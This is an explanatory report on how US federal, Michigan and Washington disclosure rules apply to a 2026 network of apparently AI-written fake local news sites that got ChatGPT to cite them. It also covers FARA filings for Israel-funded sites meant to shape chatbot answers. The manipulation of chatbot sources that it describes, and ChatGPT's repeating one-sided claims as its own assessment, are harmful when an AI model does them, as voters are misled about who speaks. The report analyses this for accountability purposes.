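A super PAC is already a political committee, so it must report its spending on all the sites, including the "news" sites that contained no express advocacy. But it does not have to list every small payment separately. Under the FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 3X*, a committee must list an independent expenditure separately once its spending for or against the same candidate passes $200 in the year.

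If a super PAC had spent nothing else on McCann's race, it could include the $25 opinion site in a lump sum for small items. If it had already paid for television advertisements supporting McCann, it would have to itemise even the $25. If it had paid a consultant $30,000, it would have to itemise the spending in all ten races and name the consultant in its report.

Even then, the form has no field for the websites' addresses, so a reporter would have to match the amount, the date and the ten candidates to the network.

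### If a campaign asked for the sites

Spending is not independent if the spender coordinates it with a campaign. The eCFR's *What does “coordinated” mean?* defines coordination as acting in cooperation, consultation or concert with a candidate or party committee, or at its request or suggestion. If McCann's campaign had asked a nonprofit to build the Beacon, the nonprofit would not have to file Form 5, but the cost might count as a contribution to the campaign.

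The FEC tests for "coordinated communications" by looking at who paid, what the message contained and how the spender dealt with the campaign. According to the eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?*, the dealings can qualify without a formal agreement, for example if the spender hired a vendor who had advised the candidate in the previous 120 days and who used inside knowledge of the campaign's plans. But a campaign can answer a question about the candidate's position on an issue without coordinating, so a consultant could have asked McCann's staff about affordability.

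However, the content part of that test covers only public communications and broadcast, cable and satellite messages. Articles on the operator's own websites are neither, so they wouldn't meet the test even if a campaign had dictated them.

Unless an exemption applies, other coordinated spending is still an in-kind contribution (a gift of goods or services instead of money), which the campaign must report. In 2026, an individual could give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, and corporations, including incorporated nonprofits, could give nothing. If an incorporated nonprofit paid its consultant to build McCann's two sites at the campaign's request, the roughly $1,600 they cost would apparently be an illegal contribution.

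The nonprofit might claim that the rules don't cover the project because it paid nothing to publish the articles online. Correct the Record, a super PAC that worked openly with Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, made a similar argument for much of its spending. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected the FEC's broad reading of the internet exemption in that case, which makes it hard to argue that a consultant's fee is exempt merely because the finished articles are posted online for free.

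The Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination* (2024) treats republishing a campaign's own material separately from creating sites at the campaign's request. Someone who pays to republish the material makes a contribution, even if the campaign knew nothing about it. The campaign does not have to report receiving that contribution unless the republication also meets the test for a coordinated communication. Brief quotations that illustrate a candidate's position and material in a genuine news story or editorial are exempt.

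Copying whole pages from McCann's website would fairly clearly count as republishing campaign materials. An AI paraphrase is harder to classify because the rule covers republishing materials "in whole or in part" and was not written with automatic rewording in mind. An investigator would need to compare the articles with the campaign's pages.

None of this would apply to an unpaid volunteer's work, which is exempt even if the volunteer works with a campaign. McCann's staff could have asked a supporter to build the Beacon and given them the text, and the supporter's unpaid work would still not be a contribution. If the campaign paid the bills, it would have to report those payments as its own spending.

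There is no public evidence that any campaign did ask, and Bot Mutiny does not mention any campaign text on the sites.

### When a report should appear

If a nonprofit or individual had spent more than $250 on a race by 30 September, the quarterly report was due on 15 October, about two weeks before NPR published. Spending on articles published from October to December goes in a report due on 31 January 2027. An operator who published the opinion articles only from October, and spent less than $1,000 on each race in the final weeks, could legally have reported nothing until almost three months after the election.

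Super PACs and campaigns had to file a post-election report by 3 December, covering money up to 23 November. Their year-end reports are due on 31 January.

News coverage up to early December does not appear to mention a spending report for the sites or a complaint to the FEC about them. This is weak evidence that neither exists, because a report might describe the work vaguely and the FEC keeps complaints confidential until it closes the case, although complainants often publicise them. Even if no report is on file in February, that would not establish a violation, because a volunteer would have had no spending to report.

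### Who could enforce the rules?

Anyone can complain to the FEC, including an opposing campaign. The complaint must be in writing, signed, sworn and notarised. The FEC notifies the people named in the complaint and gives them 15 days to respond. Its commissioners then vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that somebody broke the law, and they need four votes to open an investigation.

A complaint should identify the person it accuses, but the FEC has handled cases against unknown respondents. The complainant could describe the sites and attach VisionHeight's findings. The FEC's lawyers could then demand customer records from the domain registrar and the hosting company. But four commissioners would first have to approve this, without knowing whether the operator was a super PAC, which would have to file reports, or a volunteer, who wouldn't. The complaint would be much stronger if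 somebody had already found signs of a large payment.

In 2026 the FEC didn't have four commissioners to cast those votes. The six-member commission lost its quorum at the end of April 2025 and had only two commissioners, both Democrats, the whole time the network existed before the election. Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that by December the commission had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Staff continued to process and publish spending reports, so any report the operator filed would still have been made public.

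Two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, would bring the commission to four members. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that a Senate committee advanced them on 1 December in a party-line vote. The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December. Every enforcement decision would then have to be unanimous if they were confirmed, so both Democrats and both Republicans would have to agree to investigate a network that promoted mostly Democrats.

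The law stayed in force throughout. Garrett (2025) explains for the Congressional Research Service that a restored commission can enforce it later, and that the Justice Department can bring criminal cases without the FEC. The time limit for a civil case over the network would run until autumn 2031. Criminal prosecution is less likely because it requires a knowing and wilful violation and, for reporting offences, at least $2,000 in a year. A network that cost $940 could not reach that figure, but one built by a paid consultant might.

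A complainant who gets no answer can also sue the FEC after 120 days. Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC, brought such a case over a different complaint, and the FEC responded in April 2026 with its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). If a court finds the delay unlawful and the FEC still doesn't act within 30 days, the complainant may sue the alleged violator directly. That would let a private party demand the registrar's records, but by then many of the candidates in question would probably be running for re-election.

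## Could the sites claim the legal exemption for news media?

An operator who spent enough on the opinion sites to owe the FEC a report could still have argued that the sites were news media. Federal law exempts news stories, commentary and editorials from campaign finance rules, so a newspaper can endorse a House candidate without reporting what the editorial cost. The argument would be weak for these sites but not absurd, because the FEC has treated partisan publishers generously.

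The press exemption, 52 U.S.C. § 30101(9)(B)(i), covers stories in a newspaper, magazine, broadcast or "other periodical publication", unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. FEC rules extend it to websites. Congress wanted to protect the media's "unfettered right" to cover and comment on campaigns, according to a 1974 House report quoted in the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2022) of a complaint against the progressive publisher Courier Newsroom.

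### The FEC's test

The FEC first asks whether the speaker is a "press entity", a term that neither the statute nor the rules define. It looks at whether the speaker is in the business of regularly producing news, commentary or editorials, and no single fact is decisive. Neither political bias nor telling readers how to vote disqualifies an outlet.

If the speaker is a press entity, the FEC asks who owns or controls it, and whether it was acting as the press in the case at hand. Both questions come from a dispute over Reader's Digest. The magazine had commissioned a computer reconstruction of Senator Edward Kennedy's car accident at Chappaquiddick, and sent tapes of it to television stations in January 1980. After somebody complained that this was an illegal corporate attempt to influence the presidential election, the FEC sent the company 15 questions.

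In *Reader's Digest Ass'n v. Federal Election Commission (FEC)*, federal district judge Leval (1981) thought that merely investigating the press could discourage political reporting. The FEC therefore had to settle whether the exemption applied before it investigated anything else. Until then, it could ask about ownership and whether Reader's Digest had distributed the tapes in its role as a magazine publisher. It could not ask about sources, motives or connections with a campaign, and about half of its 15 questions exceeded these limits.

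Leval also said the exemption would not cover a partisan newspaper that hired "an army of incognito propaganda distributors" to denounce a candidate on street corners. This example matches the 2026 network less closely than it appears to, because Leval objected that the street-corner work had nothing to do with selling newspapers, and the network's operator did at least publish articles.

In *FEC v. Massachusetts Citizens for Life* (1986), the Supreme Court refused the exemption to an anti-abortion group for a special election edition of its newsletter. The group had used different staff and printing facilities than usual and sent the edition to far more people. The FEC now compares disputed material with an outlet's ordinary output, including who produced it and how they reviewed and distributed it.

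### Partisan publishers that qualified

In 2005 the FEC unanimously approved the exemption for Fired Up!, a company with political blogs on three states and one on national issues, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *FEC says political web log exempt campaign law*. The company called its content "unabashedly progressive". In 2008 the FEC approved the exemption for Melothé, a planned internet television station that was likely to support only Democratic candidates. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2010-08* (2010) also exempted the films of the conservative group Citizens United and the cost of marketing them.

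Courier Newsroom's case was more like this one, because the complaint accused it of running sites that posed as local newspapers. Tara McGowan, a Democratic digital strategist, ran the company, and the conservative group Americans for Public Trust filed the complaint in 2020, according to Axios' *FEC tosses case against progressive news network* (2022). Courier had paid to show people articles featuring Democratic candidates running in their area.

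The commissioners nevertheless voted 6–0 to dismiss the complaint. The FEC noted that Courier hired experienced journalists and published a significant number of articles unrelated to elections. It also found no sign that Courier used different people or a different review process for its election articles than for its other articles.

### Star Spangled Media's request

The Morning Mirror, a website that the company Star Spangled Media set up in March 2024, is a better match for the Kalamazoo Beacon. The company asked Arizona's Citizens Clean Elections Commission, rather than the FEC, for a ruling on the exemption. The FEC does not appear to have ruled on the site.

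Star Spangled Media's *Advisory Opinion Request* (2024), written by a lawyer who had also represented Courier, described a for-profit company with a left-of-center viewpoint. The company published political and non-political stories, endorsed nobody and relied on grants from nonprofits. It paid to promote its articles, often ones featuring officials or candidates, on Facebook, Google and other news sites, and wanted to do the same in Arizona. It asked the commission to confirm that this would not be "campaign media spending" under the state's disclosure law, and that the company was not a "covered person", meaning one who must file reports.

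The Arizona Citizens Clean Elections Commission replied a month later in *Advisory Opinion 2024-05* (2024). It used the FEC's test because it considered Arizona's exemption indistinguishable from the federal one. Its staff found about nine stories on the site about subjects such as left-handed baseball pitchers, and just over 40 items that included profiles of officials and candidates, mainly in Michigan and Pennsylvania. The profiles seemed to come largely from the candidates' own websites. The site had no masthead, bylines or address.

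The commission still accepted that the Morning Mirror was a press entity, and it took the company's word that no party, committee or candidate owned it. But it could not tell whether the political articles went through the same editorial process as the others. It therefore neither granted the exemption nor ruled it out, and said it would need more facts.

Two months later, the Tow Center reported in Columbia Journalism Review that the company had spent $88,938 on 90 Meta ads, all promoting individual Democrats. The ads covered 34 state legislative districts in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Forward Majority, a Democratic-aligned super PAC, had prioritized 31 districts in those states, and the ads covered 29 of them.

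Someone choosing 34 of the three states' 533 districts at random would hit about two of Forward Majority's targets. That comparison somewhat overstates the evidence of a link, since any group hoping to elect Democrats would pick competitive districts. The other evidence is harder to attribute to coincidence. The Tow Center found 22 ads on the website of an advertising agency that Forward Majority used, and the names of their image files began with "FwdMaj". The hidden author field on the Morning Mirror's first three articles contained the name David Cohen, which is also the name of a Forward Majority founder.

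The agency had also posted 46 of 53 ads before the articles they advertised appeared on the site. A newspaper normally writes a story before deciding whether to promote it, but here the advertising often seems to have come first. The Arizona commission lacked this kind of evidence about the editorial process.

This evidence does not establish who controlled the company. Columbia Journalism Review acknowledged that its evidence did not disprove the company's statement about ownership, and neither Forward Majority nor the agency answered the magazine's questions. If the super PAC controlled the Morning Mirror, the site would lose the ordinary exemption.

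### An unclear owner in Illinois

The FEC faced a similar problem with a group of Illinois publications, including the DuPage Policy Journal. A 2016 complaint accused them of promoting Tonia Khouri, a Republican House candidate, under the guise of local news. Dan Proft was a part-owner of their publisher and the treasurer of a super PAC, Liberty Principles PAC. The publications had stated on earlier versions of their websites that the PAC was funding the print editions. The publisher replied that it ran hundreds of local stories a week and that Proft did not control day-to-day coverage.

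The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2019) concluded that it had too little information about ownership to decide whether the exemption applied. It dismissed the claim of coordination for lack of evidence, and a claim about republished campaign material partly because the sums were probably modest. The FEC's *MUR #7148*, its public record of the case, lists a 2–2 vote on whether to pursue the publisher and the PAC over missing disclaimers. The proposal got only two of the four votes it needed, so the FEC never used its legal powers to find out who owned the papers.

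In the center's *Newsroom or PAC?*, Brendan Fischer of the Campaign Legal Center called the exemption "the third rail of campaign finance" because, he said, neither party wants to decide what counts as a media organisation.

### Would the Kalamazoo Beacon pass?

The Beacon's short history would not disqualify it, since the FEC does not require a publisher to have a track record. It published sixteen stories in about six weeks, or roughly one every three days. Some real newsletters appear that often, although the network's articles went up in batches. If an internet television station could qualify while supporting only Democrats, supporting only McCann may not disqualify the Beacon either.

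But the FEC relied on Courier's reporters and its non-political coverage, while the Beacon has no known reporters and wrote only about McCann. Even the Morning Mirror covered baseball pitchers. The operator could ask the FEC to consider all 37 sites together, with perhaps 600 articles among them. That would help show regular publication, but it would also make the operation look more like a campaign, because the other sites promoted candidates too.

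If applied mechanically, the comparison with ordinary output would favour a publisher that had only ever campaigned. Massachusetts Citizens for Life lost because its election edition differed from its usual newsletter. The Beacon had no usual edition to differ from, so each story about McCann closely resembled everything else on the site. If the Beacon relied on that resemblance, the FEC would have a good answer, because it has long held that the exemption covers "press activity, not campaign activity by a press entity".

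The ten opinion sites have a slightly better argument than one might expect, because editorial pages normally urge people to vote for candidates. But newspapers publish editorials alongside other work, and a site that publishes only editorials about one candidate is hard to distinguish from a campaign leaflet.

The sites' ownership could defeat the claim, regardless of how they looked. If a party, political committee or candidate controlled them, the FEC would exempt only genuine news accounts that were part of a pattern of "reasonably equal coverage" of opposing candidates. The Beacon would fail that test because it had no stories about Bill Huizenga. The FEC's 2019 analysis cites a staff report on a website that had many articles supporting the Alaska politician Joe Miller. Staff accepted that the publisher was a press entity but concluded that its one-sided coverage put it outside the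 exemption. The report is less useful against an independent operator, because the FEC cites it when discussing outlets owned by candidates or committees.

On the public evidence, the Beacon would probably fail the test if the FEC decided the question. But the FEC might not decide it, because the case against the Illinois papers ended without a ruling and a restored commission could easily split evenly again.

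### Should officials decide who is a journalist?

Sean Cooksey, a Republican commissioner, voted to dismiss the Courier complaint but wanted a broader exemption. In *Statement of Reasons of Commissioner Sean J. Cooksey*, he argued that the First Amendment protects everyone who publishes, rather than a profession whose members the government chooses. To decide whether a publisher was a "press entity", the FEC had looked at such things as a publication's binding, schedule and revenue, and Cooksey thought this question had become unworkable online. He would drop the question and ask only whether the publisher was independent of parties, committees and candidates and was engaged in press activity, which could include occasional articles by one person.

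There is a strong case for ignoring bias when applying the exemption. If officials could withdraw it from publishers they considered too partisan, they could use that power against NPR, which exposed the 2026 network, as well as against the network itself. In October 2024 a group of conservatives complained to the FEC that NPR had favoured Democrats so consistently that it should lose the exemption. The FEC dismissed the complaint and the group sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Lacy v. Federal Election Commission*.

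Napoli (2025), who studies media policy, argues the opposite in *Distinguishing Journalism from Political Influence Operations*. He says the FEC looks at a publication's form rather than its substance, which invites political operations to imitate newspapers. AI makes the imitation easier because it can fill a site with articles and make it seem active. Napoli is especially critical of the Illinois decision. The FEC had far more power to investigate than the person who complained, yet it closed the case because the ownership was unclear. He suggests this gives anyone planning such a site a reason to make its ownership as confusing as possible.

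Napoli's remedies would exclude some imitators from the exemption but might not exclude the Beacon. He suggests requiring a press entity to devote at least half of its budget or workforce to journalism. The Beacon's operator may have spent nearly all of a tiny budget on producing articles, so the FEC would still have to decide whether those articles were journalism. Another proposal would deny "bona fide" status to stories that independent fact-checkers had found false, but nobody has reported a false statement on the Beacon. His suggestion that the FEC study when an outlet publishes looks more useful. If the Beacon stopped producing stories on election day, that would be decent evidence that it was never a local newspaper.

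The two positions are closer on ownership than they seem. Cooksey would still have the FEC ask whether a party, committee or candidate owns the outlet, which it can answer without judging anybody's journalism. *Reader's Digest* also allows the FEC to ask this at the start. So even under Cooksey's generous version, the network's operator would need to show independence from parties, committees and candidates. It would not necessarily have to name the owner, though. Star Spangled Media told Arizona's commission who did not own it, without saying who did, and the commission accepted the answer.

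### What the exemption would change

The exemption would matter most to a nonprofit that had paid a consultant $30,000 for the network. The nonprofit would no longer have to file reports with the FEC on the ten House races, and the money would not count towards making it a political committee. An unpaid volunteer would gain little, because the internet exemption already covers a volunteer's costs.

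The exemption could also cover the sites' advertising. The FEC exempted Citizens United's marketing along with its films, so a nonprofit whose sites qualified could argue that a ChatGPT ad for one of their editorials needed no disclaimer or report, even if the ad quoted a line asking people to vote for McCann.

The nonprofit would not lose the exemption just for misleading readers. The FEC asks whether a publisher is independent of parties and candidates, but not whether readers know who the publisher is. A nonprofit that passed the test could let people in Kalamazoo believe the Beacon was an ordinary local newspaper, and federal law would not require it to file anything that corrected them.

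## Do state laws or other federal rules require disclosure?

The network also promoted candidates for state and local office. Federal disclaimer and reporting rules don't cover those races, whether or not the sites count as press, so any duty to name the payer would come mainly from state law. Michigan is the obvious state to examine because ChatGPT cited the network's Wolverine State Report every time NPR asked it about five city council candidates there.

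The office a candidate is seeking determines which law applies. Sean McCann is a Michigan state senator, but the Kalamazoo Beacon promoted McCann for Congress, so federal rules apply to the Beacon and override Michigan's. An article about a city council candidate falls under Michigan law, even if its author also wrote about McCann.

### Michigan's "paid for by" rule

The *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* requires the payer's name and address on a "billboard, placard, poster, pamphlet, or other printed matter" that refers to an election or a candidate. It has separate rules for paid radio and television advertisements and for recorded phone calls. The version current in July 2025 does not mention websites, and a web page isn't printed matter in any ordinary sense.

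A state regulation makes the answer less certain. The Michigan Department of State's *Michigan Administrative Code* also requires an identification on any "other medium used for campaign purposes", a description that fits a website built to win votes. But the regulation requires only the identification that the act provides for, and the act provides none for websites. Knowingly violating the act's labelling rule is also a crime, punishable by up to 93 days in jail, a $1,000 fine or both, and courts are usually reluctant to extend a criminal law beyond what the legislature wrote. The state could try to apply the regulation to the Wolverine State Report, but it would probably have the weaker argument.

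Even a win on that point might not be enough. The act lets an individual who is independent of candidates and committees leave their name off a printed poster, so a volunteer could expect the same treatment for a website. Michigan also exempts most messages that don't contain express advocacy. In the 60 days before a general election, some of these messages still need the payer's name, but only if they go out by radio, television, mass mailing or recorded call. The network went online during that period, but the rule doesn't cover websites, so an article that merely praised a council candidate would need no label. Bot Mutiny does not mention whether the Wolverine State Report asked anyone to vote.

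Michigan's reporting rule is a greater risk for an operator who spent more than a trivial amount, because it isn't limited to particular media. MichiganVotes' *2026 Initiative Petition 1* (2026) reproduces much of the act alongside proposed changes. Under the existing wording, someone who spends more than $100 in a year on independent express advocacy must report it within 10 days. The report names the filer, whoever received the money, and anyone who contributed more than $100 towards the spending.

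An operator who hired no one would have spent about $25 a site, which is below that threshold. A nonprofit that hired a $30,000 consultant would have spent about $811 a site, which is far above it if the articles contained express advocacy. The nonprofit might even have to register as a committee, since Michigan's definition starts at $500 and does not mention a group's major purpose.

The operator could again claim to be a publisher. Michigan excludes spending by a newspaper, magazine or "other periodical or publication" on stories and editorials in the regular course of publication. Unlike the federal exemption, Michigan's applies regardless of who owns the outlet, so in theory even a party-controlled site could use it. The state might answer that a site created seven weeks before an election has no regular course of publication.

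### What Michigan voters changed

Michigan voters changed these rules in the same election that the network was trying to influence. They approved Proposal 2, which limits the political influence of large government contractors, expands campaign finance transparency, and adds "internet communication" to the list of items that must carry the payer's name and address (Braddock, 2026, *Proposal 2 approved by Michigan voters. Here’s what happens next*).

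The new rule came too late to apply to the 2026 network and would probably not have covered it anyway. Its definition of an internet communication follows the federal wording almost exactly, so it covers only paid placement or promotion. The rule would require a label on a paid ChatGPT advertisement for a council candidate, but not on an article on the operator's own site.

Proposal 2 also requires labels on "electioneering communications", which identify a candidate within 100 days before a general election and target the voters in that race, even if they don't ask for a vote. The definition lists several media, including paid internet communications, and ends with "any other form of general public communication". That phrase could be read to include unpaid websites, but the narrower reading seems better, because the limit to paid internet communications would have little effect if the phrase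 covered unpaid ones. The secretary of state has yet to write the rules on what counts as targeting, and nobody has tested the clause.

By 5 November, Michigan's biggest utilities had sued to block Proposal 2. They argue that its restrictions on political giving violate free speech, according to *DTE, Consumers sue to block ‘money out of politics’ proposal* (Hermani, 2026). Under its terms, if a court strikes down one part, the rest stays in force, so the labelling rules could survive even if the utilities win.

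### Washington's broader rule

Washington State requires disclosure on political advertising even if nobody paid to place it on another website. Its campaign law defines political advertising to include articles and digital communications that appeal for votes "directly or indirectly", and written political advertising must carry the sponsor's name and address.

If the network had run a similar site about city council candidates in Spokane, the operator would very probably have had to put its name on the site under Washington state law. The state also forbids sponsors to use an assumed name, and using an invented newspaper title in place of the payer's name looks like a fairly direct breach of that rule.

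Washington also excludes news articles and editorials in regularly published newspapers and periodicals, so the operator could try the press argument there as well. A second exception covers individuals who spend very little of their own money on, say, a personal website. A volunteer with one cheap site might qualify, but 37 sites under different mastheads would be a poor fit for an exception meant for personal pages. Washington's law wouldn't cover the Beacon anyway, because the state, like Michigan, can't apply its campaign finance rules to a race for Congress.

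### State laws on AI in political advertising

VisionHeight suspected that the operator used AI to write the articles, and more than half the states have laws on AI in political messages. Most of these laws would not cover the network, because legislators wrote them to address deepfakes. A deepfake is a fabricated image, recording or video that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't. An article that accurately lists a candidate's votes is not a deepfake, even if AI wrote it. Texas passed one of the first deepfake laws in 2019, and it covers only video.

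Michigan has a deepfake law and a separate labelling rule. The labelling rule, in section 59 of the *Michigan Campaign Finance Act*, requires a "qualified political advertisement" to state clearly that AI generated all or most of it. The rule is aimed at paid advertisements with AI-made images, audio or video, so it doesn't cover text on the operator's own website.

A broader AI label would not have shown who paid for the Wolverine State Report's articles, which was NPR's main question. It would only have stated that a language model wrote them, and a human could have written the same flattering articles without needing a label.

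### Federal rules outside the disclaimer law

The rules of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, come closest to describing what the sites did. The FTC considers an advertisement deceptive if its format misleads people into thinking it is independent news. In 2011 it sued ten operators of fake news sites that promoted acai berry weight-loss products. If the Kalamazoo Beacon had published 16 stories about a diet pill, the FTC would have had a strong case. But the FTC regulates commerce, and the Beacon was promoting a candidate and apparently sold nothing. The FTC also has little authority over genuine nonprofits.

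In 2024 the FTC added a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. That would matter if one of the sites had pretended to be an existing newspaper, but nobody has reported a real Kalamazoo Beacon that the operator was copying.

The Federal Communications Commission's sponsorship rules require radio and television stations to identify on air who paid for a programme or advertisement. The rules also apply to some cable programming, but not to websites or chatbots.

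The FEC enforces a narrow ban on fraudulent misrepresentation. It stops candidates, and people working for them, from falsely claiming to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party. It also stops anyone from falsely claiming to speak for a candidate or party in order to raise money. In 2024 the FEC confirmed that the ban also applies to AI-generated material. The ban does not seem to cover the Beacon, which posed as a newspaper rather than as Bill Huizenga's campaign, and Bot Mutiny does not mention any request for donations. The ban might apply if a site had asked readers to donate to McCann while falsely claiming to act for the campaign.

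Federal law bars foreigners from spending money on American elections, and the ban is one of the few federal campaign rules that also cover state and local races. If a foreign government had paid for the opinion sites, the payment would have been illegal whatever notice the sites carried. But the ban doesn't require disclosure, and the evidence points to an American operator.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act, or FARA, applies to people who do political or public relations work in the United States for a foreign client, such as a government, political party or company. They must register with the Justice Department within ten days of becoming an agent, and before they start work. They must also file their contracts, which the department makes public. Nothing suggests that the 37 sites had a foreign client, so FARA probably doesn't apply to them. But it did apply to another set of websites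 built for chatbots, and the public learned much more about those.

### Clock Tower X

Clock Tower X is the firm of Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 presidential campaign until July of that year. Sludge (2025) reported that Parscale registered under FARA on 18 September 2025 for a $6 million contract on behalf of Israel. Responsible Statecraft quoted the contract's promise of "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", which means publishing pages in the hope that chatbots will describe a subject as the client wants.

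The firm set up at least 11 sites, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. Fact Signal presented itself as a fact-checking site, Justorium was about law, and Cognitura claimed to be a "research and education platform". They looked independent at first glance, as the Beacon did, but all carried a statement that Clock Tower X ran them for Israel. In February, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a page from another of the sites, Allyvia, with the Justice Department. The page has the notice "on behalf of the State of Israel" at the bottom.

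The filings also show that the money went through an intermediary. The June filing by Clock Tower X (2026) names its direct client as the advertising company Havas, which Israel had engaged. An attached schedule lists $4.5 million a month from April to October 2026, or $31.5 million. Adding the original $6 million and the $9 million that the Washington Examiner found in a later contract gives $46.5 million, the total in the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*. The June schedule describes every monthly payment as "Digital Advertising", so much of that total was not for websites.

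The contracts were more informative than the form's description of the work. In June the firm described its job as communications and media services for a national campaign against antisemitism, which gave no indication that chatbots were involved. Reporters knew about the chatbot clause because FARA had required the firm to file the earlier agreement, and they were writing about the clause within weeks of the registration.

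FARA also requires agents to keep filing. The U.S. Department of Justice lists 16 submissions of the firm's published material in July 2026, and registrations by individuals working on the account. In May the firm filed a supplemental statement, a periodic update that includes an agent's spending. Ten days later, *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (Cleveland-Stout and Sweet, 2026) used new disclosures to show which right-wing businesses Israel had paid through Parscale.

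Smaller jobs leave a record too. According to the Jerusalem Post, Piro, another firm that worked for Israel through Havas, told the Justice Department on 29 July about a nine-day-old, $100,000 order for online content. Prompt disclosure matters because this kind of content can be published quickly. The Israel-backed Hanover Institute published 124 reports in nine days, according to Wullman (2026). A federal spending report on articles published that fast in October might not be due until the end of January.

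It is less clear whether the Clock Tower X sites worked. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of them. The Quincy Institute reports that the campaign is succeeding, citing experts who reviewed an analysis of chatbot answers and training data by the news outlet Drop Site. Both could be right, since a model might learn a site's arguments in training without ever linking to it, but that influence is hard to trace to one source. NPR got ChatGPT to cite the 37 sites far more easily, perhaps because they had fewer competitors than a site about Gaza does.

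When the Washington Examiner asked about the sites, Parscale replied that the newspaper had not "uncovered" anything, because the firm's filings already disclosed them. His point is fair, and NPR's experience with the 2026 network was roughly the opposite. FARA applied to Clock Tower X because of whom it worked for, regardless of whether the firm had paid for placement, whether its articles urged anyone to vote, or whether a website counts as printed matter.

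The law relies on agents to be honest and register, and some don't. It also has little power over an operation run entirely from abroad, such as the Moscow-based Pravda network. But its largest gap in this case is that it covers only foreign clients. If an American donor had hired a consultant to build the Wolverine State Report, neither would have had to give the Justice Department a copy of the contract.

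## What must OpenAI disclose or check when ChatGPT cites such sites?

Federal campaign finance law makes whoever pays for a political message responsible for disclosure, so it requires very little of a company whose chatbot repeats the message. OpenAI doesn't have to find out who owns the Kalamazoo Beacon before ChatGPT cites it, or warn voters that the owner is unknown. OpenAI's own election rules restrict advertisers much more than they restrict the sites ChatGPT cites.

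### Advertisements, citations and ChatGPT's own words

A voter who asks ChatGPT about a House race could in principle see a paid advertisement, a link to a web page, and sentences that ChatGPT wrote.

OpenAI introduced advertisements in February 2026. They appear below the chatbot's answer, and OpenAI says they run on a separate system from the one that writes answers, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI says ChatGPT advertisements remain limited to the US*. A paid message urging people to vote for McCann would need a federal disclaimer, but OpenAI's policy bans political advertising. OpenAI confirmed that the ban was still in place in a 20 October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), two days before NPR began its test.

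OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bans advertisements about candidates, public policy and contested social issues, and bars all advertisements from conversations about campaigning. The ban also covers the page an advertisement leads to. An advertisement inviting people to read about McCann's plan in the Beacon might not need a federal disclaimer, but OpenAI's reviewers should reject it because the Beacon promotes a candidate. Advertisers must also give OpenAI accurate information about their ownership and affiliations, and link to a site that clearly identifies them.

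OpenAI publishes no comparable conditions for the pages ChatGPT cites. According to its help page *Publishers and Developers*, "Any public website can appear in ChatGPT search". The page advises site owners not to block OpenAI's search crawler, but it doesn't mention any check on a site's owner, age or purpose. ChatGPT could therefore link to The Beacon without payment, even though the site was unfit to be the destination of a $20 advertisement. Federal disclaimer rules don't cover unpaid links like these, because they apply to online messages on other people's platforms only when somebody pays for placement or promotion.

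The help page also says that ChatGPT tags its outgoing links so that publishers can count the visitors it sends. If the network's operator used ordinary web analytics software, they probably know how many people clicked through from ChatGPT to the Beacon.

The Beacon wrote only about McCann, so ChatGPT apparently made its own judgement that McCann had the "Most detailed published affordability plan" in the race. No federal disclaimer rule covers that statement either, since nobody is known to have paid for it. OpenAI does say that it designs ChatGPT not to conceal relevant facts in order to nudge users. The source's unknown ownership was arguably a relevant fact, but there is no sign that ChatGPT knew about it and withheld it.

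Unlike OpenAI, which bans political advertising, Google accepts election advertisements from advertisers it has verified, requires a "paid for by" notice and lists the advertisements in a public report (Richardson, 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). A political group can therefore buy a labelled message on Google, while in ChatGPT it can only hope for an unpaid citation. This is a drawback of OpenAI's ban, although an operator who wanted to stay anonymous would probably not have bought a labelled advertisement.

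### What OpenAI and Google check

OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT cites a range of sources and that the company acts on issues brought to its attention, but it gave no detail about any screening beforehand. Two partners supply OpenAI with election information. Democracy Works, a nonprofit, provides registration details and voting locations, and the Associated Press provides vote counts. Neither partnership covers questions like NPR's about which candidate has a better plan for lowering prices, so ChatGPT has to look elsewhere on the web.

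Google's spokesperson, Davis Thompson, told NPR that the company took "swift action" over the site that had ranked on its first page of results in early October. Bot Mutiny doesn't report which policy the site had broken. It was most likely the ban on "scaled content abuse" in Google's spam policies, which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings. One of the policy's examples is creating several sites to hide the scale of the content, which fits 37 websites filled in batches fairly well. Google would still have to conclude that the articles offered users little value, and the operator could point to the articles' links to voting records.

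Another rule forbids "doorway" sites, which target particular regions and funnel visitors to one page. It seems to fit the network less well, because no account describes such a page. Google's spam rules also cover attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search engine. Google made this explicit only on 15 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*.

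Google's strictest rules on ownership apply to its news services. A site should name its publisher and the company or network behind it, and disclose any sponsorship, to be eligible for Google News. Search Engine Land reports that Google can penalise a site in Google News for concealing its ownership or purpose. But a page that breaks these rules may still appear in ordinary search results, so Google doesn't make every website identify its owner either.

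Google publishes much more than OpenAI about the tactics it punishes. OpenAI may still have a filter, since a company may keep its methods private to make them harder to evade. NPR's test recorded only the answers, so it can't show whether ChatGPT assessed the Beacon and found it acceptable or didn't assess it at all.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids all users, not only official campaigns, from mass-producing messages that support a candidate, even by implication. If the operator wrote the articles with ChatGPT, they very probably broke that rule, and OpenAI may have account records that it could investigate to learn about them. But VisionHeight only suspected that AI wrote the material, and nobody has reported which company's model might have written it.

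### Campaigns that optimise openly

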